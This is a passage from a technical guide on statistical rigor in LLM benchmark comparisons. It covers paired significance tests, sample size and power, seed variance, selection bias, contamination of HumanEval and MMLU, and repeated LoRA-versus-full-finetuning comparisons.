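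(b − c)²/(b + c) = (12 − 20)²/32 = 2.0

The result is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so this gap of 4.9 points is not significant. The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is about 16%. The formula is an approximation that works best with many disagreements. An exact calculation that treats the 32 disagreements as coin tosses gives 22%.

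The paired standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −1.8 to 11.6 points. If the experimenter ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −5.5 to 15.3 points.

The same gap would be significant if the models disagreed on fewer problems. If the second model had solved everything the first one did plus eight more problems, the exact p-value would be 0.8%. With 10 disagreements in its favor and 2 against, the p-value would be 3.9%. A reader who knows only the two scores can't run this test, because it requires the results for each problem.

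Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the exact version to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They show that if two models are equally good, the variance of the gap is the share of questions on which they disagree, divided by the number of questions. A compressed model may disagree with the original on only about 10% of questions. At an accuracy of 50%, an unpaired calculation would then overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one case, compressing part of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points over several benchmarks. An unpaired comparison couldn't establish that the loss was real, but the paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

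Kübler and colleagues test only for a decline, which halves the p-value. Researchers checking a finetuned model for forgetting can do the same if they choose this test before they see the results. A drop that is not significant doesn't show that the model has kept its abilities. Showing that requires an equivalence test.

The same method works for comparing prompts. Jadhav and colleagues applied McNemar's test to their 27 prompts on HumanEval+, pairing each model's results on the same problem under two prompts. Researchers can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions at random and recalculates the gap. Wang shows the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer for this kind of data.

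### How many questions a small gap requires

A test can fail to find a real difference because it has too few questions. Its power is the chance that it finds a gap of a given size significant. For a power of 80%, the number of questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

where δ is the true gap and *v* is the paired variance per question. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a gap of 2 points and a paired variance of 0.25, this gives 7.85 × 0.25/0.0004, or about 4,900 questions. The table shows the number for other gaps, and for two similar models that disagree on only about 10% of questions.

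| True gap (points) | Questions needed, variance 0.25 | Questions needed, variance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,600 | 7,850 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 1,960 |
| 3 | 2,180 | 870 |
| 5 | 785 | 314 |
| 10 | 196 | 78 |

At a variance of 0.25, a gap must be about 11 points to be detected with 80% power on HumanEval's 164 problems, but only about 1.2 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Averaging several attempts per question lowers this variance. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller concludes from a similar calculation that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

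Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If a finetuning method truly adds 2 points, a paired HumanEval comparison with one program per problem has about an 8% chance of producing a significant result. To be significant, the observed gap would have to be at least 7.7 points, almost four times the true one. About one in twelve of these significant results would favor the worse method.

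Averaging a model's HumanEval and MMLU scores makes comparisons much noisier than using MMLU alone. The gap between the models has a standard error of 3.9 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on MMLU, so the average of the two gaps has a standard error of about 2 points. Wang recommends dividing each gap by its standard error before combining benchmarks, so that the noisier one doesn't dominate.

### Related questions and high scores

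The formulas so far assume the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about the same passage. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each group of related questions as a unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for one Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error.

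Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much such groups matter on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of the same school mathematics problems. A test of 100 problems from 100 different templates had a chance error of 2.7 points. With 10 versions each of only 10 templates, the error was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The standard correction multiplies the error by

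√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group.

The correction could matter for MMLU, which averages 246 questions in each of its 57 subjects. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that models' rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects. If the question-by-question differences between two models were correlated at only 0.01 within subjects, the standard error of the gap would be 1.9 times as large.

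The correction is appropriate for a claim about academic knowledge in general, because a different benchmark would have covered different subjects. It would exaggerate the error for a claim about MMLU's 57 subjects in their existing proportions. Qiu found this kind of exaggeration on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Grouping the problems by topic and difficulty seemed to make the scores much noisier, but the effect disappeared when every test had the same mix of topics and difficulties.

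HumanEval has a different weakness, its small size. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is worst for scores close to 0% or 100%. A model that solved all 164 HumanEval problems would have a standard error of zero, as though its true score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays accurate near those extremes, or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval for a perfect HumanEval score runs from 97.7% to 100%. For 160 solved problems it runs from 93.9% to 99.0%, while the usual formula gives 95.2% to 99.9%.

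Wang considers the usual method adequate with more than 100 questions. The choice of method makes little difference for HumanEval scores in the middle of the range. When comparing two models, the exact version of McNemar's test avoids the problem.

### Comparing two models or two methods

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another. Papers on finetuning usually want to show that one method is better than another, which is harder. A method produces a different model each time it runs with a new training seed. For S training runs per method, N questions and K attempts per question, the variance of the gap between two methods' average scores is

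Var(gap) = 2σ²(seed)/S + σ²(data)/N + 2σ²(prediction)/(S × N × K)

Here σ²(seed) is the variance between training runs in a model's expected score on the test, σ²(data) is the variance between questions in the two methods' true difference, and σ²(prediction) is the prediction variance of one model. The formula assumes that σ²(seed) and σ²(prediction) are the same for both methods. Sampling more answers reduces only the last term, so it can't make up for training each method only once.

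Suppose HumanEval scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that data noise adds 1.5 points to the standard error of the gap, and prediction noise adds 3.7 points with one run and one attempt. These values are invented, but close to Wang's figures for a typical pair. They give the following results.

| Training runs per method | Attempts per problem | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
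|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Five training runs with one attempt each are more informative than one run with 20 attempts. In practice the thresholds would be somewhat higher, because researchers must estimate the variation between runs from only a few runs.

To measure how much scores vary between training runs, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the random initial weights. The final HumanEval scores averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. On MMLU the standard deviation was 0.49 points, but the models were still scoring at chance level, so this figure is a poor guide to how much MMLU scores vary among models that score above chance. When the researchers compared the probabilities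 of the full answer texts instead, the models scored 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points.

Those results are for pretraining. Finetuning usually involves much less training, but its results can vary more. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) used LoRA to finetune Qwen3-8B on artificial data, with three runs per method. It reports standard deviations for three of the methods, ranging from 0.15 to 0.35 points on MMLU and from 0.6 to 0.8 on MBPP. The new method beat an older one by 0.7 points on MMLU and 0.8 on MBPP. These gains are similar in size, but only the MMLU gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

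The variation was larger in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents finetuned Qwen3-4B. On programming tasks, the final models from one agent averaged 70.5% over three training seeds, and those from the other averaged 63.9%. But the second agent's scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so even this 6.6-point gap is not significant.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned models to reason in Greek. When they trained one LoRA configuration three times with different seeds, the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. This range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so format problems may explain part of the difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos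 calculated that, with this much variation, a study would need about 11 training runs per method to detect a gap of 6.3 points with 90% power, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

Rerunning only the evaluation doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs of the same method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, while repeated evaluations of a single trained model typically differed by about 0.6 points.

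A significant result from single training runs can also be misleading. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) finetuned a model with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, on datasets of four sizes. With the first training seed, results seemed to improve steadily with more data, and one of the improvements was significant. With three new seeds, the average results for the four sizes were almost identical. The significance test had correctly detected a difference between two trained models, but that difference came from the seed, not the amount of data.

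Madaan and colleagues suggest that researchers can use the variation between seeds to judge whether one pretraining dataset is better than another. This variation is usually smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, so it allows finer distinctions. Wang objects that this ignores data noise, since the models from every seed are tested on the same questions. Variation between seeds is enough to show that a method reliably raises scores on HumanEval's 164 problems, but a claim that the method improves programming in general has to allow for data noise too.

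Few studies have measured this variation because training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons of finetuned models across several seeds are rare. Most published gaps are therefore differences between two trained models, even when a paper draws a conclusion about two methods.

### Reporting the best of several settings

Researchers often try several settings, such as learning rates, and report the highest score. That score is too high on average, because chance errors probably helped it come out highest. If eight settings are equally good and their scores have independent chance errors, the highest score will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true value.

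The table shows this bias for a model that scores about 50% on HumanEval or 65% on MMLU. It uses Wang's rule for paired noise and includes only the error that the settings don't share, which is 2.8 points per setting on HumanEval and 0.28 on MMLU. The last column gives the chance that the best setting beats an equally good rival that was tested only once.

| Settings tried | Bias in standard deviations | Bias on HumanEval (points) | Bias on MMLU (points) | Chance of beating an equal rival (%) |
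|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 67 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 89 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 94 |

A new method can seem almost 4 points better than an equally good one on HumanEval just because its developers tried eight settings and ran the older method once. Variation between training seeds would make the bias larger. Choosing the prompt, temperature or checkpoint that scores best on the test has the same effect, as does reporting only the most favorable of several benchmarks.

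If both methods get the same number of tries and their scores are equally noisy, the bias cancels out on average, although both scores are still too high. Researchers can avoid the bias altogether by choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. MMLU has validation questions they can use to choose settings. HumanEval has none, so they have to use other programming problems.

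## What if the model or its finetuning data has seen the test?

More questions and more training runs reduce chance error, but they can't correct for contamination, which occurs when the pretraining or finetuning data contains test questions or close copies of them. Training on the same kind of task can also give a model an advantage, even if the data contains no test questions. The table shows how each kind of exposure affects three common comparisons.

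| Exposure | Two methods, same base model and data | Two datasets, same base model | Different base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the pretraining data | Mostly cancels out | Mostly cancels out | Favors the base model that saw more of the test |
| Test questions in the finetuning data | Favors the method that memorizes more | Favors the dataset with more test questions | With the same data, favors the weaker base model, which has more to gain |
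| Practice on the same kind of task | Favors the method that picks up the format faster | Favors the dataset that most resembles the test | Favors the base model that had more practice |

If two finetuned models share a base model that has seen the test, comparing them only partly cancels out the effect of that exposure. Problems that both models have memorized can't be used to tell which one programs better, so the gap between their scores shrinks. And if one finetuning method erases memorized answers while another preserves them, the first method will seem to have damaged the model's abilities.

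Leaks in the finetuning data can do more harm. Suppose a dataset contains solutions to 10 HumanEval problems that the model would otherwise fail. If the model learns all 10, its score rises by 10/164, or 6.1 points. A significance test doesn't guard against this. Suppose a second model is finetuned on an equally good dataset without leaks, and the two models get the same results on every other problem. The exact version of McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.2%, correctly detecting a difference between the models that comes only from the leaked solutions.

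A leak matters less if the model could already solve the leaked problems. Suppose a dataset leaks L problems, and the model would solve a share *a* of them anyway. If it learns a share *m* of the rest, its score rises by

L(1 − a)m / 164

A model that has memorized 20 leaked HumanEval problems gains 6.1 points if it would otherwise have solved half of them, and 1.2 points if it would have solved 90%.

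### Test problems in pretraining data

HumanEval's problems were new in 2021, but they have since spread on GitHub. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched the site for each of the 164 prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were copies of the original dataset.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) measured how much of HumanEval was in two public collections of pretraining data, the Pile and the Stack. For each reference solution, they found the 500 most similar stretches of code by counting the characters that would have to change. They then ran a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores variable names. They counted a solution as seen by the model if either measure gave a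 perfect match.

By this standard, 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions were in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, even though the Stack's makers had already filtered out text that matched the benchmark. The table gives the results for the largest model in each of three families. The scores for matched problems are derived from the published totals.

| Model | Pretraining data | All problems (%) | Problems with a match (%) | Problems without a match (%) |
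|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | The Stack | 30.5 | 65 | 22.6 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | The Pile | 14.6 | 60 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-12B | The Pile | 9.8 | 50 | 4.2 |

The three models keep the same order without the matched problems. Memorization probably explains only part of the difference between the last two columns, because a solution that many people have already written is likely to be short and simple. Riddell and colleagues checked whether the matched problems were easier on MBPP. StarCoderBase did better on the problems it had seen than on the others, but models trained on the Pile generally did worse on those same problems, so the problems were not simply easier. The check is less informative for HumanEval, because many problems had matches in both sets of training data.

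MMLU questions have spread as well. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) scanned 513 of them for matching text, classed 13.8% as contaminated, and estimated that this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. A copy of a question does not always include the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found one MMLU question almost word for word in Llama's training data, along with its answer. It found another on a page without the options or the answer, which helps a model less.

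Researchers can rarely correct a comparison of different base models for exposure to the test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers don't publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders can't calculate the overlap without the data.

### Rewordings that pass the filters

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for sequences of n words, called n-grams, that also appear in the test. OpenAI searched for 13-word sequences in GPT-3's training data and 50-character sequences in GPT-4's. This method is fast, but it can miss test questions that have been slightly reworded.

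In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from such rewordings. They had a strong language model repeatedly rewrite each test item until a filter no longer flagged it. They reworded MMLU questions and changed the style, names and implementation of HumanEval programs. Then they finetuned models on the rewritten tests and scored them on the originals.

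After training on rewritten versions of the tests, Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and Code Llama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval. Even training on HumanEval solutions translated into C raised Code Llama's Python score to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues compare the 81.1% with 67.0% for GPT-4, but Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 88.4%. The gains are far larger than an ordinary leak would cause. The Llama 2 models, for example, were trained on the rewritten test 16 times and on no other data.

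The study also compared ways of finding the rewordings. Embedding search, an alternative to word matching, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for texts with similar numbers. Yang and colleagues added a step in which GPT-4 reads the closest matches and judges whether each is the same problem. The table gives F1 scores on HumanEval, where 1 means that a method flagged every copy and nothing else.

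| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in Python | Translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sequences of 10 words | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Embedding search requires a threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as a match, and no single threshold suits all of MMLU. Abstract algebra questions resemble one another so closely that a low threshold flags many unrelated pairs, while a high one misses reworded sociology questions. Word matching can also raise false alarms, such as when two different questions both have the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Using a language model to check the matches reduces both problems, but it can check only the candidates the embedding search finds.

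### Leaks in datasets for finetuning

With this method, Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming requests and solutions written by an OpenAI model. They found 13 in Evol-Instruct-Code and 26 in CodeExercise-Python, two other finetuning datasets.

In Wang, Ivison and colleagues' comparison of twelve datasets, finetuning LLaMA-13B on CodeAlpaca raised its HumanEval score by about nine problems. CodeAlpaca's rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems could account for all of that gain, although finetuning on ShareGPT produced almost the same gain.

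Some of these matches are probably coincidences. One is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which any large collection of beginner's exercises is likely to contain. Matton and colleagues suggest that there are only so many short, self-contained programming problems, and that a large machine-written dataset may cover most of them. Overlap affects the score the same way whether it comes from copying or coincidence.

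MMLU is less vulnerable because it is much larger. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 76 MMLU questions in one part of the instruction dataset FLAN, which could raise a score by at most half a point. But that part makes up only 1.6% of FLAN, so the whole dataset may contain more.

In *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) measured how removing the overlap changes scores. For each HumanEval problem, they found the largest share of its word sequences that appeared in any single training example, then averaged these shares over the benchmark. Most code datasets had an overlap of about 5%. The team removed examples from three datasets until their overlap was also about 5%, and finetuned Llama 3 8B on the original and reduced versions of each. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, which draws on recent contest problems.

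| Finetuning data | Overlap before cleaning (%) | Examples removed (%) | HumanEval, before and after (%) | LiveCodeBench, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct | 43.2 | 2.8 | 68.3 → 65.9 | 15.3 → 13.0 |
| Code-Feedback | 30.5 | 3.4 | 64.0 → 56.7 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| Codefuse-Evol-Instruct | 8.9 | 0.7 | 61.0 → 59.1 | 13.5 → 12.3 |

The model trained on Code-Feedback solved five more HumanEval problems than the one trained on Codefuse-Evol-Instruct before cleaning, but four fewer after. The Code-Feedback model's LiveCodeBench score rose slightly after cleaning, which suggests that the HumanEval points it lost had come from leaked answers.

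The evidence is weaker for the other two datasets. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct had the most overlap, but its HumanEval score fell by only 2.4 points, and its LiveCodeBench score by almost as much. The removed examples may simply have been useful training data, or the changes may be due to chance. Even the 7.3-point drop for Code-Feedback is about the smallest difference that a single pair of training runs can detect.

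Wang and colleagues suspect that some leaks remained, because their filter checked only for matching words. Finetuning on the cleaned Magicoder-Evol-Instruct still led to a HumanEval score of 65.9%, compared with 54.9% for 40,000 examples the team selected itself. On LiveCodeBench, the team's selection did better, with 16.5% against 13.0%. A researcher's choice between the two datasets would therefore depend on which test they used.

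A dataset can keep its reputation for being clean even after a paper reports leakage in it. *WaveCoder* (2023) used embedding search to check a version of Magicoder's data and reported serious leakage from HumanEval. *AutoCoder* (2024) then built a new dataset from Magicoder-Evol-Instruct and a sister dataset, on the grounds that both had already passed contamination checks. *AutoCoder* also compared the new dataset's code with the benchmarks character by character, which can miss a solution written differently.

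Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested this kind of data on the company's model Command R Refresh. Adding evol-instruct, a widely used set of 110,000 machine-written programming examples, raised the model's HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems written for the study, did not change. This is consistent with a leak, but LBPP's problems are harder, so training on simple functions may not help with them. With only 161 problems, LBPP could also fail to detect a gain of several points.

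### An audit of a recent model's data

Filters still miss most rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of its training data. They searched all of the finetuning data and 1% of the pretraining data for what they call semantic duplicates, examples that would teach a model to solve a test problem even if they share little of its wording. For instance, MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

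Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark similar to HumanEval, which they did not audit. Seven standard filters applied together, including the one used for Olmo 3, removed only 0.57% of these duplicates. The language model that judged which matches were duplicates wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. With hundreds of candidates per problem, that is enough to produce several false matches for each, so a stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs.

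The team then finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MBPP's problems and tested it on both halves. Exact copies raised the score by about 17 points on the duplicated half and by 2 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates (rewordings) raised it by 9 and 7 points, respectively. Excluding leaked problems from the score would therefore remove most of the advantage from exact copies but not from semantic duplicates. Some of the gain on the other half may also be a real improvement in programming, which makes it hard to separate contamination from ordinary learning.

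### Practice without the questions

In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that the practice named in their title may affect scores more than contamination does. It means using knowledge of a test's format or subject during training, for example by including multiple-choice questions from other sources. Unlike contamination, this breaks no rule. Developers began to describe such practices openly around the end of 2023. Qwen's developers, for instance, mixed instruction data into pretraining.

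The study compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Models with more computation behind them score higher, so the researchers estimated each model's training computation C as 6 times its number of weights times its number of training tokens. They then fitted this equation to the MMLU scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the amount of computation at which models start to do better than guessing. The slope α is how fast accuracy rises with computation beyond that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. On MMLU, θ was about 7 points.

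Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then finetuned every model on the same data before testing it. Each model made three passes over about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, which come with MMLU as an extra training set. The 7-point advantage disappeared, and the new estimate of −0.5 points was not significant. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some went from chance-level scores to well above chance. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the ranking, and one moved by 16.

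Newer models' lead on MMLU also vanished when the software compared the probabilities of the answer texts without showing the models a list of options. If the lead had come from memorized answers, this change of format should not have mattered much. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use that method, and newer models had no significant lead on them until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The researchers could also recreate the lead by finetuning only some of the older models on the practice questions, and remove it again by finetuning all of them.

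The extra training may have harmed the newer models, since several of them got worse at the standard learning rate. The team therefore used a lower rate for them. When it instead gave each newer model the best of five learning rates, the estimate moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

The adjustment worked less well on MMLU-Pro, where it removed only about a fifth of the newer models' advantage. This may be because MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. With six wrong options removed from each question, the remaining advantage shrank from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

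The study found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, though the initial gap was smaller. A finetuning dataset can therefore raise an MMLU score by several points just by including multiple-choice questions, as Flan V2 may have done.

### Potential and performance

An adjusted score describes a model that nobody has released. Someone who downloads a chat model gets the skill it already has at answering questions, and that skill is useful wherever it came from. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept this point in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They say the adjusted score measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after preparation, and they recommend ordinary testing for models that are ready for use.

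They argue that potential is the better guide for choosing a model to finetune, because rankings by potential are more consistent across benchmarks. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which did not include MMLU or HumanEval. Agreement between two benchmarks' rankings (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.52 with ordinary testing and 0.76 when every model first trained on examples of the task.

The objection is stronger when comparing finetuning methods, because the extra training changes the weights that those methods have just set. If one model comes from LoRA and the other from full finetuning, their adjusted scores also depend on how well each responds to another round of training. The adjustment is more useful for asking whether one dataset taught a model more than another, or only prepared it better for the test.

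Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the idea to finetuned math models in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B finetuned for reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel first gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning on one solved problem. They then continued the training on the test questions, without the answer key, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Afterward the gap almost disappeared, though DeepSeek's version, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a lead.

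The finetuning may still have taught the models something, because the preparation was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the base model may have quickly learned some of what the others already knew. The choice of practice material also matters. When Wang and Heckel prepared one model with ordinary finetuning, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They also point out that MMLU's extra training set is mostly reading comprehension, quite unlike the test.

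### Looking for leaks without the training data

When developers don't publish their data, researchers have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it has seen the test. Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system parts of HumanEval prompts that left the task ambiguous, and it produced exactly the benchmark's reference solution. This is strong evidence that the system had seen those problems. But a model trained on reworded problems would probably not reproduce the original text, so failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test.

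*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes several more systematic methods. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of a question's least probable tokens, which should be higher if the model was trained on that question. Ordinary phrasing can also raise the average, and training on a reworded version of the question may not raise it. Another method checks whether the model has memorized the order of the questions in the published test, but this fails if the model was trained on them separately or in shuffled order.

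Deng and colleagues test whether a model has seen a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces the exact text has probably seen the question, because knowing the subject should be little help in guessing which of the many possible wrong answers was used.

This test's results are hard to interpret. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* applied it to the same 513 MMLU questions and flagged 72.5% on average across six models, over five times the share it had found by matching text. Some of the difference may come from rewordings that text matching missed. But *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that models could guess a small percentage of hidden options even in newly written questions, probably because the options followed a pattern. In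 MMLU's Moral Scenarios, every question has the same four options, so a model could fill in the hidden one without having seen the question.

To detect whether a model has seen a code problem, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, combine several signs, including how closely the model's program resembles the reference solution and whether it works. Their method beat eight others in most tests on eight code benchmarks. But a model that programs well can also write a correct program resembling the reference without having seen the problem, so these signs can't prove exposure.

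### New and reworded questions

Researchers can write new questions instead of searching for leaks. *MMLU-CF* (2024) is a replacement for MMLU that draws on a broader range of sources and applies three rules to reduce accidental leaks. It publishes a validation set but keeps the test questions private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on MMLU-CF and 88.0% on MMLU.

The new questions may also be harder, so the 14.6-point difference is not a measure of contamination. LBPP has the same problem because it includes only problems that a strong model had failed to solve. All 28 models in Matton and colleagues' comparison scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, but they would have done so even without leaks.

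Changes in ranking are more informative than the drop in scores. Mistral Large came first on HumanEval but fifth on LBPP, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from eighth to 14th, though scores on the two tests were strongly correlated overall. A model that falls behind other models on new problems may have been trained on the old ones, or it may be worse at hard problems.

Rewording the original questions preserves their subject matter but can make them less clear, as with Lunardi and colleagues' paraphrases. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* replaced direct wording with indirect references in 100 MMLU questions from six subjects, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points. It fell by 19.8 points in law, but each subject had only about 17 questions, so that drop amounts to three or four questions per model.

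Testing on new questions doesn't remove the effect of training on similar ones either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested their models on GPQA, whose makers restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, which was too recent to have spread widely. Newer models scored higher on both than older models trained with the same amount of computation, but the lead disappeared once every model had been trained on the same set of multiple-choice practice questions.

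## What happened when comparisons of finetuning methods were repeated with better tuning?

Many papers claim that one finetuning method beats another, often partly on the basis of HumanEval scores. In early 2026, three teams repeated such comparisons and tuned the training settings for each method, especially the learning rate. Most of the advantages reported earlier shrank to a point or two, or disappeared.

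### LoRA against full finetuning

Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that LoRA matched full finetuning, but most of their tasks are easy for newer models. Later studies had conflicting results. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) cites one team that found no loss in performance from QLoRA on MMLU and another that found a loss across several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

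They then ran their own comparison with Llama 2 7B, using full finetuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. In one experiment, they trained the models on 20 billion tokens of Python files, which is closer to a second round of pretraining than to ordinary finetuning. In another, they used about 110,000 programming questions with answers. Each model wrote 50 programs per HumanEval problem, which removes most of the prediction noise.

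| Method | HumanEval after 20 billion tokens of Python files (%) | HumanEval after four passes over the questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 35.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 41.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 49.8 |
| Full finetuning | 26.3 | 47.0 |

On the Python files, LoRA at rank 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to reach the score that full finetuning had reached after about 4 billion. On the questions and answers, LoRA at that rank did as well as full finetuning, which peaked at 49.7% after eight passes. At the lower ranks, which are more common in practice, LoRA scored clearly lower than full finetuning.

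The 3.9-point gap on the Python files is close to the smallest difference HumanEval can reliably detect, even with 50 programs per problem. But full finetuning also beat LoRA at all seven shorter training lengths. A parallel experiment with mathematical web pages produced a larger gap on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with full finetuning at 29.3% and LoRA at 20.3%.

The tie on the questions and answers is less certain. After four passes, LoRA at rank 256 had a pass@1 2.8 points higher than full finetuning at a sampling temperature of 0.2, but full finetuning was ahead at 0.8.

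The training settings also leave some doubt about the size of the gaps. In the question-and-answer experiments, LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full finetuning, but the settings for the Python files list the same rate, 0.00001, for both methods. Biderman and colleagues report searching for the best rate for each method, so LoRA may have needed that low a rate there. If LoRA would have learned more at a higher rate, the measured gap of 3.9 points is too large. LoRA's deficit on large amounts of new data is still probably real, because in the mathematics experiment it had four times the learning rate of full finetuning and scored 9 points lower.

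HumanEval scores also depended on α, the constant that scales LoRA's added matrices. At rank 256, an α of 512 gave much better scores than an α of 256 or 32 at every learning rate. Some earlier studies had kept α fixed while raising the rank and concluded that rank makes no difference.

Leaked test problems may explain part of the 11-point gap at low ranks, if full finetuning memorizes more than low-rank LoRA, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The training questions and answers came from Magicoder-Evol-Instruct, which overlaps heavily with HumanEval. When Wang, He and colleagues removed the overlapping examples, Llama 3 8B's score fell by only 2.4 points.

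Biderman and colleagues also trained models on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, code and other tasks. The best LoRA model scored 50.9% on MMLU and the best fully finetuned one 50.7%, and higher LoRA ranks did no better than lower ones. MMLU has enough questions to detect a gap of little more than a point, so this is fairly strong evidence that the choice of method hardly affected MMLU scores in this setting.

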